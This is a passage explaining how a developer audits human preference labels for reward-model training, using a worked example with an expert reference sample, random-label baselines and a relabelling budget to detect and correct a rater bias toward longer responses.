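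The developer gets a second label for 1,000 random pairs, and the two labels agree 68% of the time. That would imply an accuracy of 80% if errors were independent. The developer compares agreement by topic to look for unclear guidelines, and has both vendors label some of the same pairs because vendors can differ. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one vendor's raters mostly gave clear preferences, while another's gave many weak ones. The developer keeps disputed pairs for now, because the agreement rate doesn't show whether raters are more often wrong on disputed pairs or on unanimous ones.

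The developer suspects that response length is skewing the raters' labels, and finds 6,000 pairs in which one response is at least twice as long as the other. To create a reference sample, experts who can't see the raters' labels judge 600 of these pairs and 200 of the remaining 14,000, checking facts and running code.

| Pairs in the reference sample | Number | Raters' labels correct |
|---|---|---|
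| Much longer response is better | 400 | 85% |
| Much shorter response is better (conflict pairs) | 200 | 40% |
| Similar lengths | 200 | 75% |

Accuracy on the 200 conflict pairs is 40%, below the 95% band around chance, which is evidence of a shared preference for length. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of each group, still looks acceptable at about 74%. This step can catch shared errors only if they are linked to a feature the developer thought of and the experts don't make the same mistakes.

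**Random-label baselines.** The developer sets aside the 800 reference pairs, then trains one reward model on the raters' labels for the remaining pairs and 19 more on coin-flip labels for the same pairs. The model trained on the raters' labels ranks 30% of the conflict pairs and 82% of the other reference pairs correctly. The coin-flip models rank between 41% and 58% of the conflict pairs correctly. If the raters' labels were uninformative about the conflict pairs, the model trained on them would score below all 19 coin-flip models 5% of the time. This step shows whether the reward model has learned the raters' error. If it had ranked 60% of the conflict pairs correctly, it would have generalised correctly despite the error, and the developer could reasonably have trained on the labels as they were.

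The developer keeps the 13,800 remaining pairs with similar lengths because most of their labels are correct. The 5,400 remaining pairs with a large difference in length need attention because about 1,800 of them are conflict pairs, and nobody knows which. Flipping every label that favours the longer response would introduce more errors than it corrected, since 74% of those labels are correct.

The developer can afford expert labels for another 2,000 pairs. Only 57% of labels are correct on the 1,260 pairs where raters chose the shorter response, but relabelling those pairs first would make the data favour length more strongly than before. It would correct mistakes only on pairs where the longer response is better, and labels on conflict pairs would still be 40% accurate.

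Choosing the 2,000 pairs at random from the 5,400 avoids this problem and raises label accuracy on conflict pairs to about 62%, so most of their labels are correct. About 900 expert labels would bring that accuracy to 50%, and a developer who can't afford that many should consider discarding all 5,400 pairs. That would remove about 1,600 wrong labels and 3,800 correct ones, but the reward model might still score long answers higher because of its pretraining.

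Even the experts will find no better response in some pairs. The developer should remove the pairs where both responses are bad, and keep the individual labels for pairs that depend on taste. After retraining, the developer tests the reward model on a new reference sample, because the first one influenced the choice of data. If the model still ranks most conflict pairs wrongly, the developer should get more expert labels before using the model to train a policy.
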